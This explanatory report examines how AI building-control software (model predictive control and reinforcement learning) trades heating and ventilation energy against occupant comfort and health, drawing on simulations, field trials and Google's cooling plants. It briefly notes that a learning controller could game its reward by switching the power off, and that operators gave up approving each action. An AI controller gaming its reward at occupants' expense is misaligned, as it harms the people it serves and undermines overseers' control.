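# Trade-offs between energy savings and occupant safety in AI-controlled buildings, and how operators can see them

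## How automated building control saves energy, and when the saving costs safety

Building automation uses sensors, computers and motor-driven valves, dampers and switches to run a building's heating, cooling, ventilation and lighting without a person at each device. Buildings use roughly 30% of the world's final energy, and heating, ventilation and air conditioning (HVAC) is the largest part of that, according to *From Data to Valves* (2026), which documents a self-learning controller for cooling valves. *Lessons learned from field demonstrations of model predictive control and reinforcement learning* (Khabbazi, Pergantis and colleagues, 2025) puts the world's yearly HVAC energy bill at around a trillion dollars.

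Engineers have spent more than three decades developing software that sets temperatures and airflows automatically, and some of it now learns from data. Designers usually program it to reduce energy use within limits that protect occupants, such as a minimum temperature and a minimum supply of fresh air. How much an energy saving reduces their safety depends on which limits the designers set and how strictly the software enforces them.

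### From the sensor to the supervisory controller

In a classroom in winter, a wall sensor might measure 19.5 °C when the setpoint, the temperature the equipment must reach and hold, is 21 °C. A small control loop compares the two temperatures and opens a hot-water valve, then closes it as the gap shrinks. Most such loops use a method called PID, which sets the valve according to the size of the gap, how long it has lasted and how fast it is changing. The loop receives no data on electricity prices, tomorrow's weather or who is in the room.

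A large building contains many of these loops, and they share equipment. *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* (Haghighat Damavandi, Papurello and colleagues, 2026) uses a four-storey college building in British Columbia as its reference. The building has ten air-handling units, which condition its air using fans, filters, and heating and cooling coils. One unit supplies six classrooms and an office, so changing a single setting on it affects the air in all seven rooms.

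The building management system (BMS) connects the loops, reads the sensors, sends commands and stores the history. The operator, who is responsible for running the plant, uses it to follow what is happening. The setpoints traditionally come from written rules, which engineers call the sequence of operations. A representative set in the review by Haghighat Damavandi and colleagues holds rooms at 21 °C from 7:00 to 22:00, lets them fall to about 16 °C at night, and supplies air at about 13 °C all year. Anyone can read and check such rules, but they don't change when a class moves to another room or a warm spell arrives in March.

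A supervisory controller sits above these layers and replaces the fixed numbers in the rules with new ones, often every few minutes, which the loops underneath then follow. Roughly three-quarters of the field tests that Khabbazi and colleagues collected used this arrangement; in the others, the software moved valves, dampers or compressors directly. Keeping the old layers gives the building something to fall back on. In one system that *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes, the controller returns the cooling plant to the written sequence when none of its available actions is safe.

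Two further protections, interlocks and overrides, can counteract the supervisory controller. An interlock is a device-level cut-out that stops equipment when a reading crosses a limit, regardless of the software's commands. An override is a human command that replaces the automated one.

### Planning and learning

Model predictive control (MPC) uses a mathematical model of how the rooms warm and cool, along with a weather forecast, to search for the cheapest acceptable plan for the coming hours. It applies only the first step, measures what happened, and plans again. In the field tests, the steps mostly lasted between five minutes and an hour, and the plans reached two to 24 hours ahead. MPC may warm an office before dawn, for example, because it predicts a cold morning when heating will be expensive. However, each building needs its own model, which someone has to build and calibrate.

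In reinforcement learning (RL), the controller receives a number called the reward after each action. The reward falls when energy use rises, and it also falls when a room leaves its permitted range. Over many trials, the controller learns which actions earn the highest total reward in which conditions. Greg Pavlak, an architectural engineer quoted in Penn State's *Engineers help artificial intelligence to learn more safely in the real world*, points out that switching the power off gives a perfect energy score. Only the penalty for discomfort stops the controller from learning to do this.

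An untrained RL controller could take years to learn in a live building, so every RL field study in the review by Khabbazi and colleagues first trained its controller in a simulator. Before deployment, such a controller learns about people only what the simulator includes and the reward takes into account.

The same review reports that designers of MPC systems often wrote indoor temperature as a soft constraint, which the controller may break at a penalty weighed against energy use. They mostly wrote equipment limits as hard constraints, which the controller may not break, so the software often protects the compressor more firmly than the occupants. There is a good technical reason for the soft temperature limit. A room can start the day already too cold, and a controller with a hard limit would then find no permissible plan.

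### Comfort, health and life safety

Three kinds of limit matter in an occupied building, and the consequences of breaking them differ greatly. Breaking a comfort limit is unpleasant, as when an office is heated to 19 °C but its staff want 21 °C. Breaking a health limit, such as the minimum outdoor air a crowded waiting room needs to dilute airborne infection, can cause illness. The third kind requires life-safety functions to work in an emergency, such as escape lighting when smoke fills a corridor and the mains power fails.

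The same equipment can affect comfort, health and fire safety. Too little ventilation makes a meeting room stuffy, lets a virus build up in a hospital ward and, where the fans also clear smoke, can let smoke block an escape route. A bedroom temperature that a healthy adult finds merely chilly can make a frail resident ill, so the same temperature may be a comfort limit in one room and a health limit in the next.

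Much of the technical literature does not make these distinctions and uses "safety" for what it measures as comfort. This usage is normal in control theory, where a system is safe if it stays within the limits its designer specified, whatever they are. For example, the abstract of *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Energy-Efficient HVAC Control in Multi-Zone Residential Buildings* (Ziadi, Rochd and colleagues, 2026) describes a "safety-certified" framework for "safety-critical building systems" and reports a formal certificate with a margin of 2.003 °C. The paper defines the "safe set" as every state in which all eight zones of a simulated residential site in Morocco are between 20 and 26 °C, which is also its comfort band. It lists discomfort, damaged equipment and wasted energy as the harms of worst-case violations, but not illness.

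The margin is half the width of the band, 3 °C, less an error allowance of about 1 °C in the proof, and is unrelated to any temperature that harms a person. The certificate is also a claim that rooms which start inside the band stay there. Yet over the simulated year, the certified controller had at least one zone outside the "safe" band in 15.4% of time steps, which is hard to reconcile with that claim at face value. The abstract reports that violations fell by 67% compared with a rule-based controller, but omits the 15.4% figure.

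Pavlak similarly defines the "safety critical factor" of his own building research as breaking nothing and keeping occupants comfortable. These are reasonable engineering goals, but a care home or hospital operator who buys a controller called "safe" for meeting them may believe that it protects against more than breakage and discomfort.

### Removing waste and giving up margin

Energy savings come from two sources that look alike on a meter. Take an invented room that loses 50 watts for every degree by which it is warmer than the air outside. The lower comfort limit is 21 °C, and outdoors it is 1 °C. Holding the room at the limit takes 1,000 watts. Now suppose that a badly written rule runs the cooling coil at the same time and removes 600 watts, so that the radiator has to supply 1,600. A new controller locks the cooling out. Later, somebody lowers the setpoint to 19 °C as well. Over ten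 hours, ignoring sunshine and body heat, the figures are:

| Operation | Heat supplied | Heat removed by cooling | Room temperature | Violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heating and cooling together | 16 kWh | 6 kWh | 21 °C | none |
| Cooling locked out | 10 kWh | 0 | 21 °C | none |
| Setpoint lowered as well | 9 kWh | 0 | 19 °C | 20 K h |

The last column is in kelvin-hours (K h). One kelvin-hour is one degree outside the limit for one hour. Locking out the cooling saves 6 kWh of heat and 6 kWh of cooling without the occupants noticing. Lowering the setpoint saves 1 kWh more, but leaves the occupants two degrees below the limit for ten hours.

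Once the cooling is off, the room is on what engineers call the frontier, the set of operating points where saving more energy means violating a limit more. The designer picks a point on the frontier by choosing how heavily violations count against energy, as *Comfort as a Constraint or as a Cost in Reinforcement Learning* (Liebeskind, Bhend and colleagues, 2026) showed for a simulated house with a heat pump.

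Waste in real buildings is seldom easy to identify. A rule that supplies air at 13 °C all year can make a chiller cool air that a heating coil nearer the room then warms again. Often this only wastes energy, but in a humid climate the process may also dry the air. A controller that eliminates it based on temperature alone could leave rooms damp.

The Moroccan simulation contains both kinds of saving. Over the year, the rule-based controller used 8,330 kWh and had a zone outside the band 46.6% of the time. The certified learned controller used 8,126 kWh and cut that share to 15.4%. The other learned controller used 6,034 kWh and had a zone outside the band 37.8% of the time. Both learned controllers used less energy than the old rules and improved comfort, which is mostly evidence that the old rules were poor. Choosing the second learned controller over the certified one would save about 2,100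 kWh a year but leave a zone outside the band far more often.

Discomfort also varied between zones. Under the controller that used less energy, a 16 m² zone with up to eight occupants accumulated 10,713 K h, an average of 1.2 degrees outside the band for every hour of the year. The reward in Ziadi and colleagues adds up degrees of violation by zone, so a degree of violation in this room counted no more than a degree in a room with three people.

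Some reported savings are overestimated because they are measured in only part of a building. Khabbazi and Kircher (2026), in *Small HVAC Control Demonstrations in Larger Buildings Often Overestimate Savings*, simulated a two-zone building in Indiana during a five-day cold snap, with an advanced controller in charge of a quarter of the floor area. The controller kept its zone at the lowest permitted temperature most of the time, and the zone's heating cost fell from $10.17 to $8.34, an apparent saving of 18%. But heat leaked in from the other zone, raising the heating cost there by $1.21. The building as a whole saved $0.62, or about 1.5%, which was a third of the apparent saving in dollars. The people in the controlled zone bore the whole drop in temperature.

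### How much does a building forgive?

In *Software Engineering for AI-driven Building Operation*, Zech, Hammes and colleagues (2026) consider the danger modest, drawing on two Austrian research projects that used learned control and digital models in buildings. They expect routine failures to waste energy, cause discomfort or wear equipment. They consider critical failures, such as frozen pipes or equipment fires, rare because thermal mass (the heat stored in walls and floors) slows every change, interlocks block dangerous states, and building codes require protective measures whatever the software does. In their reading, the EU's AI Act also treats the risk as modest.

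Zech and colleagues treat explanations and manual overrides as conditions for using AI building controllers at all, because facility managers are legally responsible for safety and comfort and have to explain failures to tenants and regulators. A manager who cannot understand a controller's decision cannot override it with confidence. A manager who stops trusting the controller will switch it off, and then it saves no energy.

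The opposing view is that buildings absorb many errors but not all of them. Thermal mass buffers temperature, but it doesn't dilute a virus, and after a week of heat it keeps bedrooms warm at night. An interlock needs a sensor reading to trip. Haghighat Damavandi and colleagues list the quantities that control specifications name: temperature, pressure, carbon dioxide, humidity, carbon monoxide, filter pressure drop, flow and air velocity. None of these measures bacteria in a water pipe or infectious particles in a ward. Codes set minimums for a type of building, and a particular resident may need more.

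Frailty also makes it harder for operators to notice unsafe conditions. Managers usually learn that an office is cold from complaints, but a resident with dementia may not complain, and infections are hard to trace to earlier airflow. Everybody notices frozen pipes and fires, so they are a doubtful guide to how often less visible failures occur.

Neither side has a count of harms that would settle the matter. Zech and colleagues say that they used no formal empirical method and that their experience covers HVAC and lighting but not air quality or fluid distribution, the areas where the unmeasured hazards lie. The opposing case rests on plausible mechanisms, which do not show how often harm occurs.

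Field experience is still limited. Khabbazi and colleagues found that only 4% of 2,892 papers on model predictive control and reinforcement learning (RL) for HVAC covered field demonstrations. They reviewed 104 field papers covering 206 tests. By their counts, only 23 of those tests used RL, 20 in commercial buildings and three in residential ones. They judged that 71% of the field demonstrations used protocols that may give unreliable estimates of savings. The more reliable tests averaged energy savings of 22% in homes and 15% in commercial buildings, weighted by duration.

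*Machine Learning for Energy Management in Buildings* (2025), a wider review that also covers lighting and hot water, found 73 real-world deployments and rated MPC the most ready for use. Both reviews count published studies, so they miss unpublished commercial installations. In the more recent *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Heat Pump and Underfloor Heating Control* (2026), a controller trained entirely in simulation heated a real home in Madrid with only limited comfort violations, in the mild weather of late March and early April.

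Of these trials whose length Khabbazi and colleagues could establish, 29% in homes and 46% in commercial buildings lasted less than a week, and only 59 in total ran for a month or more. A week is long enough to record a cold room, but a test that short would rarely detect a harm that occurs once in several years of a building's operation.

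## Temperature limits in heated homes: what each degree costs

Two controllers are hard to compare fairly in a real house because each cold week happens only once. In a simulator, researchers can replay the same fortnight as often as they like. Liebeskind and colleagues did this, keeping the house, the weather and the occupants the same for every controller, and varied only how strictly each one had to respect the temperature limits.

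The house comes from BOPTEST, a public collection of detailed building simulations for comparing controllers. It is in Brussels, has a floor area of 192 m² and is home to a family of five. A 15 kW heat pump warms the floor, and there is no cooling. Every 15 minutes the controller sets how hard the compressor works. The family is home until about 7:00 and from about 20:00 on weekdays, and all day at weekends.

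The permitted temperature band is centred on 22.5 °C and is narrower when somebody is home. Its width also varies between test periods. The strictest band is 22 to 23 °C, and the widest, for an empty house, is 12.5 to 32.5 °C. The results below are averages over three 14-day periods outside the summer.

### Hard and soft limits

Written out, the hard formulation of a temperature limit is:

> minimise total energy, subject to zero violation in every step

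The soft formulation is:

> minimise the total of (energy + *w* × violation)

Here the violation is how many degrees the house is outside its band, and *w* is a weight the designer picks in advance. Each weight gives a different solution.

Both versions push the house towards the edge of the band. Heating uses energy, so on a winter night the lowest permitted temperature uses the least. Zhang, Frison and colleagues (2024), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Heat Pump Control*, point out that the best solution to a heating problem therefore typically lies on the boundary between permitted and forbidden states. A controller that finds this solution leaves almost no margin, so a wrong forecast or an open window is enough to put the house outside its limits.

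### A weight that adjusts itself

MPC can handle a hard limit inside the optimisation that it solves at each step. A reinforcement learner has only its reward to learn from, so its designers need some other way to express "never". The usual method adds a Lagrange multiplier, written λ. This is a weight on violation, just like *w*, except that the training procedure keeps changing it:

> new λ = old λ + step size × (estimated violation − allowed violation)

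The procedure also keeps λ between zero and a ceiling. In an invented example, the allowance is 5 K h, the step size is 0.1 and λ starts at 1.0. If the learner's current policy (its rule for turning readings into actions) has an estimated violation of 15 K h, λ rises to 2.0. The higher λ penalises violations more heavily, so the learner heats more. If the estimate then drops to 3 K h, λ falls to 1.8 and the learner can save a little more energy. When this works well, λ settles at the weight that makes the violation equal to the allowance, so nobody has to guess that weight.

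Liebeskind and colleagues wanted a hard limit, so they set the allowance to zero. A violation can never be negative, so λ could only rise, and in all ten training runs it reached the ceiling of 100 they had chosen. In practice, a "hard" controller in this study was a soft controller with a very large weight. The hard MPC controller had a fixed weight of 1,000, while the soft controllers had weights between 0.02 and 2.

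The researchers had no better option, because zero violation was impossible. A test period can begin with the house already outside its band, and without cooling no controller can lower the temperature on a sunny afternoon. In theory, above a certain penalty weight, MPC's plan is identical to the hard-constraint solution whenever one exists, and otherwise comes close to the smallest possible violation. But the plan depends on the model's accuracy, and this model's predictions were typically off by about a quarter of a degree.

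The learners have a weaker guarantee because their constraint applies to the expected total violation over all training days. A policy can satisfy it and still leave the house cold on a particular morning.

### Nine controllers in one house

Liebeskind and colleagues trained two standard reinforcement learning algorithms, soft actor-critic (SAC) and deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), alongside MPC. The baseline was an ordinary feedback controller that aimed for 0.2 °C above the lower temperature limit.

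| Controller | Limit | Electricity (kWh/m²) | Violation (K h) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | none | 2.50 | 59.1 |
| MPC | soft, *w* = 2 | 2.16 | 6.5 |
| MPC | hard | 2.30 | 4.3 |
| SAC | soft, *w* = 2 | 2.11 | 13.1 |
| SAC | soft, *w* = 100 | 3.10 | 3.8 |
| SAC | hard | 2.81 | 7.5 |
| DDPG | soft, *w* = 2 | 2.13 | 14.3 |
| DDPG | soft, *w* = 100 | 2.83 | 5.2 |
| DDPG | hard | 2.76 | 12.7 |

The baseline did badly mostly because it could not look ahead. Half of its violation occurred in the two hours after the band changed, for instance when the family came home to a house that had only just begun to warm up. Both MPC controllers started heating earlier. Soft MPC used 14% less electricity than the baseline and cut the violation by 89%, so saving energy and protecting the occupants did not conflict up to this point. Switching from soft to hard MPC used 7% more electricity and removed another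 2 K h of violation.

With *w* at 2, the three algorithms differed by at most 2% in electricity use. Changing from the soft to the hard formulation raised electricity use by 7% to 33%. Liebeskind and colleagues conclude that the formulation and the weight affect energy use more than the choice of algorithm. This makes sense because all three algorithms work on the same problem and their frontiers lie close together, so changing the weight can move a controller much further than changing the algorithm.

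Their conclusion is about energy and fits the occupants' experience less well. At the same weight, the learners left the house outside its temperature band for about twice as many kelvin-hours as MPC. Despite its label, the hard SAC controller violated the limits slightly more than the soft MPC controller, and it used 30% more electricity.

The results for the learned controllers also depend a good deal on luck. Each average covers five training runs that differed only in their random starting point. The hard DDPG controller had a mean of 12.7 K h and a standard deviation of 6 K h. A house would get the controller from a single run, so its result could be well above or below that mean.

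Some of MPC's advantage is artificial, because it received information that the learners did not: perfect weather forecasts and the amount of heat the family and its appliances would give off. In the mildest of the three periods, soft SAC beat MPC at most weights.

### The price of one kelvin-hour

In the invented room that loses 50 watts per degree, each kelvin-hour of violation saved 0.05 kWh of heat, whatever the setpoint. In a real heating system, however, the energy needed to avoid another kelvin-hour of violation depends on how many the controller has already avoided.

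This price is the shadow price of the limit, and it equals the slope of the frontier. Hard MPC used about 0.14 kWh/m² more than soft MPC and avoided 2.1 K h. From unrounded values, Liebeskind and colleagues put the slope at 0.069 kWh/m² per kelvin-hour. Multiplied by 192 m², this is about 13 kWh for the whole house. Their other slopes convert in the same way:

| Part of the frontier | kWh/m² per K h avoided | kWh per K h for the house |
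|---|---|---|
| Soft controllers, *w* from 0.05 to 0.4 | 0.0004 to 0.003 | 0.08 to 0.6 |
| Soft controllers, *w* from 0.375 to 2 | up to 0.034 | up to 6.5 |
| MPC, from *w* = 2 to hard | 0.069 | 13 |
| SAC, from *w* = 2 to hard | 0.13 | 25 |
| DDPG, from *w* = 2 to hard | 0.39 | 75 |

The DDPG figure is unreliable because it divides by a difference of 1.6 K h between two averages that each vary by about 6 K h from run to run. The overall pattern is much clearer. Avoiding the last kelvin-hours costs a hundred times as much as avoiding the first, which costs almost nothing. The slow floor heating is a likely reason. In a house that is several degrees too cold, nearly any extra heat reduces the violation. But the controller has to warm the floor for hours beforehand to be sure the house is not 0.2 °C too cold when the band narrows.

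The weight *w* is itself a price, though its units disguise this. Before adding energy to violation, Liebeskind and colleagues divided energy use by a reference value of 0.5 kWh/m² per day. With energy in kWh/m² and violation in kelvin-hours, the quantity to minimise over a test period is then:

> 48 × energy + *w* × violation

A controller with weight *w* should therefore use up to *w*/48 kWh/m² to avoid one kelvin-hour, which for this house is 4*w* kWh. The limit is 0.4 kWh at a weight of 0.1 and 8 kWh at a weight of 2. The soft MPC controller did not avoid the last 2 K h because doing so would have taken 13 kWh for each. The learners' maximum weight of 100 corresponds to 400 kWh per kelvin-hour, nearly as much as the hard MPC controller used to heat the house for two weeks.

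At the other end of the scale, a small weight can keep the heating off. With *w* at about 0.07, the MPC controller's optimal plan was not to heat at all, and the violation reached 2,390 K h, an average of seven degrees outside the band for two weeks. With *w* at about 0.11, the controller did heat the house. Nobody could tell from the two weights alone that one of them leaves the house unheated. Yet designers tend to choose such weights by trial and error. Liebeskind and colleagues report that this was the case for 68 of the reward designs in a review of 79 studies. An operator could judge a shadow price in kilowatt-hours much more easily, if a screen displayed it.

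These figures all come from one simulated house in one climate. They would be different for a leakier house or one with radiators that respond quickly.

### What kelvin-hours hide

If the lower limit is 21 °C, ten hours at 20 °C and one hour at 11 °C both score 10 K h. Most people would sleep through a night at 20 °C, but an hour at 11 °C means that the heating has failed or somebody has left a window open in winter, and it could be dangerous for a frail person.

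The score is the same because a kelvin-hour count multiplies how far the temperature is outside the band by how long it stays there, and keeps only the product. Shi and Jones (2026), in *User-specified Kelvin-hour budgets within model predictive control for energy-efficient buildings*, acknowledge that violations of different magnitudes and durations can produce the same average. They chose the measure because the common alternative, the share of time spent outside the band, ignores the size of the violation and counts an hour at 20.9 °C the same as an hour at 11 °C.

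Squaring each violation before adding them up partly fixes this. The ten-hour night then scores 10, and the night with one hour at 11 °C scores 100. Shi and Jones use a squared penalty inside their controller, so it avoids deep violations more strongly than shallow ones. Liebeskind and colleagues use a linear penalty, under which the two nights score the same.

Totals can also mix heat with cold. Liebeskind and colleagues add degrees above the upper limit to degrees below the lower one, so the 4.3 K h that remained under hard MPC could come from cold, heat or both. An operator worried about a resident's health would need at least the lowest and highest temperatures and how long they lasted, as well as the total.

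### A budget that the user sets

Shi and Jones wanted to let users decide, before the controller starts, how much violation of the temperature limits they would accept. The user might be a resident or, in a larger building, the operations team. They set a budget instead of an abstract weight. For example, a budget of 0.02 K h for each 15-minute step allows an average of 0.08 °C outside the limits, or just under 2 K h a day.

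The controller keeps a running balance. After each step, it adds the allowance and subtracts the actual violation. If there is a surplus, it widens the temperature band, by up to one degree in the simulations, and saves energy. The extra width shrinks as the surplus shrinks. When the surplus is gone, the controller aims slightly inside the user's limits, with a safety margin based on its past prediction errors.

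They tested this on the same Brussels house during the fortnight around the day of the year with the highest heating load. This time the temperature band was fixed at 21 to 25 °C when the family was home and 16 to 30 °C when it was out. With a tight violation budget of 0.005 K h per step, the controller used 31.9% less energy than the built-in one and reduced the violation by 36.2%. With a budget of 0.05 K h, it used 35.7% less energy than the built-in controller, but the violation was about seven times as large.

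So nearly all of the saving was available without making the house colder for the family. Much of it probably came from heating the house less when everybody was out, since the built-in controller kept it at 20.5 °C then, although the limits allowed 16 °C. Loosening the budget tenfold added less than four percentage points to the saving.

These runs give a second estimate of the shadow price. Tightening the budget from 0.05 to 0.02 K h per step avoided about 40 K h over the fortnight and used 0.08 kWh/m² more energy. For the whole house, this is roughly 0.4 kWh per kelvin-hour, well within the range that Liebeskind and colleagues found at low weights. The agreement is approximate because the two studies used different bands and different weeks, but both suggest that the first improvements in warmth take very little energy.

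Budgets can also differ between rooms. In a simulated two-room apartment in Milan, Shi and Jones gave one room a budget of 0.02 and the other 0.05, then swapped them. Each room ended close to its own budget, even though both used the same heat pump. Giving both rooms the tight budget took only 1% to 2% more energy than giving it to one, a difference about as large as the variation between runs. In that apartment, holding a frail person's bedroom more strictly to its temperature limits would have taken almost no extra energy. The reward in Ziadi and colleagues' Moroccan simulation adds up the rooms, so it can't hold one room to stricter limits than another.

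The field test took place in an occupied family house in Switzerland with a commercial heat pump and underfloor heating. The residents helped to set the limits. The lower one was normally 21.5 °C, and the researchers reduced it in steps to 19.5 °C in strong sunshine after feedback from the residents. The controller ran for three periods of six days each:

| Period in 2026 | Budget (K h per step) | Result (K h per step) |
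|---|---|---|
| 22 to 28 March | 0.015 | 0.0145 |
| 13 to 19 April | 0.050 | 0.0284 |
| 11 to 17 May | 0.030 | 0.0278 |

Two runs ended just under their budgets, including one in which somebody opened a window and the temperature briefly dropped. In April the weather was too mild for the house to get cold enough to use up the budget. The house's usual controller, which ran in February, had almost no violation (0.0020). It used more heat, but the weather differed so much between the periods that Shi and Jones make no claim about energy savings in the real house.

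The April run also points to a weakness in the method. It ended with about 12 K h unused, and the published formula does not cap the unused balance. After a mild month without violations, a budget of 0.02 would leave a surplus of nearly 58 K h. The controller could then keep an occupied house one degree below its limit for about two and a half days during a cold spell and still be within budget. Tests of six days or two weeks are too short to reveal this. Capping the balance or resetting it every day would prevent this buildup.

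The violation budget also accumulates when nobody is home. An empty house with a lower limit of 16 °C is seldom in violation, so most of a weekday's budget is left for the 11 hours when the family is there. An average violation of 0.08 °C over the whole day can therefore mean an average of more than twice that while the family is home. Neither effect matters much to a healthy family that has chosen a small budget, but the operator of a care home would want to know about both.

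### A floor of 17 °C

*Comparative Field Deployment of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control* (Mulayim, Pergantis and colleagues, 2025) tested one controller of each kind for about a month in a 1920s house in West Lafayette, Indiana. The software protected the residents with a simpler limit, never sending the thermostat a setpoint below 17 °C, whatever the controller calculated.

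Software can always enforce this floor, because it only has to refrain from sending a particular number, but it cannot guarantee that a room will stay above a given temperature. The floor also doesn't depend on predictions, unlike the filter on Google's cooling-plant controller, which discards actions that a model predicts will cause violations. This helped in the Indiana trial, where the floor kept working the same way even after the learning controller's model drifted so far that it implied sunshine cooled the house.

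The rule prevented the control software from requesting unsafe temperatures. Mulayim and colleagues write that it ensured the house never dropped to them, but a back bedroom could have been below 17 °C without any command breaking the rule. In severe cold, a heat pump may not reach its setpoint. The thermostat also had its own sensor in a different place from the one the controllers used, and it often stopped the heating early because the air around it was already warm enough. Failures of data connections or sensors interrupted the learning controller five times, for about seven days in total. Mulayim and colleagues do not cite a health standard for the 17 °C figure.

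The controllers could still save energy by keeping the house cooler while staying well above the minimum temperature. The residents had asked for 20 °C during the day and 18 °C from midnight to 6:00, an average of 19.5 °C. The house averaged 19.9 °C under the ordinary thermostat, 19.1 °C under MPC and 18.3 °C under the learning controller.

Measured against outdoor temperature, MPC saved 18.1% of the heat pump's electricity and RL saved 20.9%. The 95% confidence intervals are wide, at 4% to 31% for MPC and 3% to 38% for RL. Mulayim and colleagues repeated the calculation using the difference between indoor and outdoor temperature, which excludes savings from letting the house get colder. The savings fell to 11.3% for MPC and 8.0% for RL. On these central estimates, more than half of RL's saving came from cooler rooms.

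The residents reported discomfort three times during the learning controller's month. The first report came on the second day, when the house became quite cold. On the other two occasions, the setpoint and the measured temperature were both 18 °C, as the residents had requested for that time, so even a limit that people choose themselves does not always keep them comfortable.

The learning controller was meant to penalize discomfort heavily. Its reward deducted $3 for each degree-hour away from the residents' target, and electricity cost $0.15 per kWh, so avoiding one degree-hour should have been worth 20 kWh, more than the 13 kWh difference between soft and hard MPC in the Brussels house. Yet the Indiana house averaged more than a degree cooler than its residents wanted.

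A separate set of internal weights determined the controller's actions. The $3 price only slightly adjusted those weights once a day during learning, and they were still changing when the trial ended. An operator who read the $3 in the settings would have misjudged how much warmth the controller was giving up.

MPC used its discomfort price directly and updated it every 12 hours. It calculated the lowest price at which a standard comfort formula predicted that, on average, fewer than 10% of occupants would be dissatisfied. It then multiplied this price by 1.1 for the day and by 0.2 for the night, when the residents accepted a cooler house. Nighttime discomfort therefore counted less than a fifth as much as daytime discomfort, which may suit healthy sleepers but would need to be reconsidered for someone ill in bed.

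A budget and a floor could work together. The budget limits how much discomfort accumulates, and the floor sets the lowest temperature the software can request. For the floor to serve as a health limit, the system would also need to measure room temperatures and raise an alarm when a room falls below it.

### What the certificate certifies

Ziadi and colleagues want to prove that a learned policy will keep every room between 20 and 26 °C, which is a stronger guarantee than a budget or a floor. Their method uses the Lipschitz constant, an upper bound on how much a function's output can change when its input changes by one unit. If two situations in a building are almost identical, the temperatures ten minutes later should be almost identical too. So if a recorded situation led to temperatures well inside the range, every sufficiently similar situation must also lead to temperatures inside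 it.

They calculated the constant for the neural network that makes the decisions and estimated the building's constants from simulated data. They then multiplied each constant by the distance between neighbouring data points. This gave a buffer of 0.997 °C, the most that an unrecorded situation should differ from its recorded neighbour. The buffer is the error allowance used in the reported margin.

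The theorem also requires all the recorded temperatures to stay inside a band narrowed by the buffer on each side, to roughly 21 to 25 °C. As evidence, Ziadi and colleagues report that a year of simulated temperatures all stayed between 20 and 26 °C, which is the original band. The temperatures may also have met the stricter condition, but the published result does not establish this.

The proof also assumes that every situation the building could encounter lies close to one in the data. Ziadi and colleagues measured only how close the recorded situations are to one another, which doesn't show how far a new situation could be from them. The buffer grows very quickly with that distance. If a set of room temperatures were 0.1 °C away from the nearest recorded set, the temperature term alone would add about 3.5 °C, more than the band's half-width of 3 °C. A hotter summer or a crowded family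 gathering could easily produce a difference that large. Ziadi and colleagues do say that the certificate's validity depends on the quality of the estimates and the operating conditions they cover.

According to the abstract, the 27.6% energy saving came from a SAC controller, but the certificate covers a controller trained with another algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO). The SAC controller often let rooms leave the band, so it could not have met the theorem's condition.

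For the certification, Ziadi and colleagues trained PPO again with 99% of the reward's weight on comfort, so the certified policy is not the PPO controller in the energy comparison either. The 8,126 kWh and the 15.4% of time steps with a violation, quoted earlier for a "certified" controller, belong to the first PPO controller, which has no certificate. Those violations therefore don't contradict the proof.

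The certified policy has no published energy figure. The first PPO controller used only 2.4% less energy than the old rules, and a version trained almost entirely for comfort probably saved less, or used more energy than those rules. Ziadi and colleagues note that certification requires a reward weighted towards comfort, because a policy that saves more energy moves closer to the temperature limits and becomes harder to certify. The study reports a large energy saving and a safety certificate, but for different controllers.

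## Cooling plants run by Google's learning controller

A large cooling plant has many more settings and limits than a home heat pump. Google first used machine learning to advise the people who ran such plants in its data centres, then let the software run the plants directly. Later it tried a similar controller on two plants that cooled occupied buildings. The energy savings became well known, but the engineers also learned how hard it is to write down everything a controller must not do.

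### From advice to direct control

In 2014, Google had a model that predicted a data centre's energy efficiency from its existing sensor data. Joe Kava of Google said people still had to make the judgements and that he wanted engineers to review the recommendations, according to Data Center Knowledge's *Google Using Machine Learning to Boost Data Center Efficiency*.

Two years later, Google (2016) reported that following such recommendations cut the energy used for cooling by 40%. It included a graph of a typical test day, on which staff turned the recommendations on and then off again. In the same post, Google reported a 15% reduction in "PUE overhead", the amount by which power usage effectiveness (PUE) exceeds 1. PUE is a data centre's total energy use divided by the energy its computers use.

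People still quote these figures, sometimes incorrectly. Data Centre Magazine (2026) describes the 40% as a result from Google's global fleet and the 15% as an improvement in overall PUE. The second claim is impossible for an efficient site. At a hypothetical data centre with a PUE of 1.12, cutting the overhead by 15% would lower the PUE to about 1.10. Cutting the whole PUE by 15% would lower it to 0.95, which would mean the computers used more energy than the entire site.

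Gamble and Gao (2018), in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control*, report that operators learned new practices from the software's advice, such as spreading the cooling load over more equipment. But carrying out the recommendations took too much effort and supervision, and the operators wanted the savings without the manual work. In the new version, the software read thousands of sensors every five minutes, chose the settings and sent them directly to the plant.

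A controller that acts every five minutes makes 288 decisions a day. In Google's podcast episode *The One With Data Centers and Peter Pellerzi*, Pellerzi, an engineer, says you would "lose your mind" if you had to adjust the knobs every two minutes. Approving each action is the most obvious form of human control over an automated system, but the operators who had to do this asked to stop. They then used their judgement mainly to set the controller's limits in advance.

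Google reports that its plants used 12% less electricity per unit of cooling when direct AI control launched and about 30% less after nine months. Gamble and Gao attribute the improvement to more training data. Both figures compare the plants with their performance before AI control, so changes in weather, computing load or equipment may account for some of the difference.

Google also acknowledged that it gave up some energy savings by keeping the controller within narrower operating boundaries than it could have used, for safety and reliability. It planned to widen the boundaries as the technology matured. The post has no figure for the lost savings, so nobody outside Google can calculate the shadow price of the extra margin.

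In a data centre, these limits mostly protect servers. Gamble and Gao say reliability matters because of the services that the servers run, and Pellerzi calls the machines the "primary focus". People work there too, but a cooling failure threatens equipment and online services long before anybody's health. Google's experience therefore shows that a learned controller can keep machines within their limits, but it is weaker evidence of how one would perform in a building full of frail people.

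### Eight safeguards from an operator's chair

Gamble and Gao list eight safeguards and describe how each affects the plant. They say little about what appeared on the operators' screens, so the last column below is an inference from how each safeguard works.

| Safeguard | Effect on the plant | What an operator could learn from it |
|---|---|---|
| Continuous monitoring | Checks whether the AI is breaking a limit | How close each reading is to its limit, if a screen displays it |
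| Automatic failover | Moves the plant to a neutral state after a violation | That something went wrong, but only afterwards |
| Smooth transfer | Prevents sudden changes during a failover | Nothing, and it makes a failover harder to notice |
| Two-layer verification | Checks each action in the cloud and again on site | That the two sets of limits disagree, if the system logs rejections |
| Constant communication | Keeps the cloud software in contact with the plant | Whether the controller is connected |
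| Uncertainty estimation | Removes actions with low confidence | Nothing, unless the system displays what it removed |
| Backup rules | Run the plant when the AI is off | What will happen after switching the AI off |
| Human override | Replaces any action by the AI | Nothing about when to use it |

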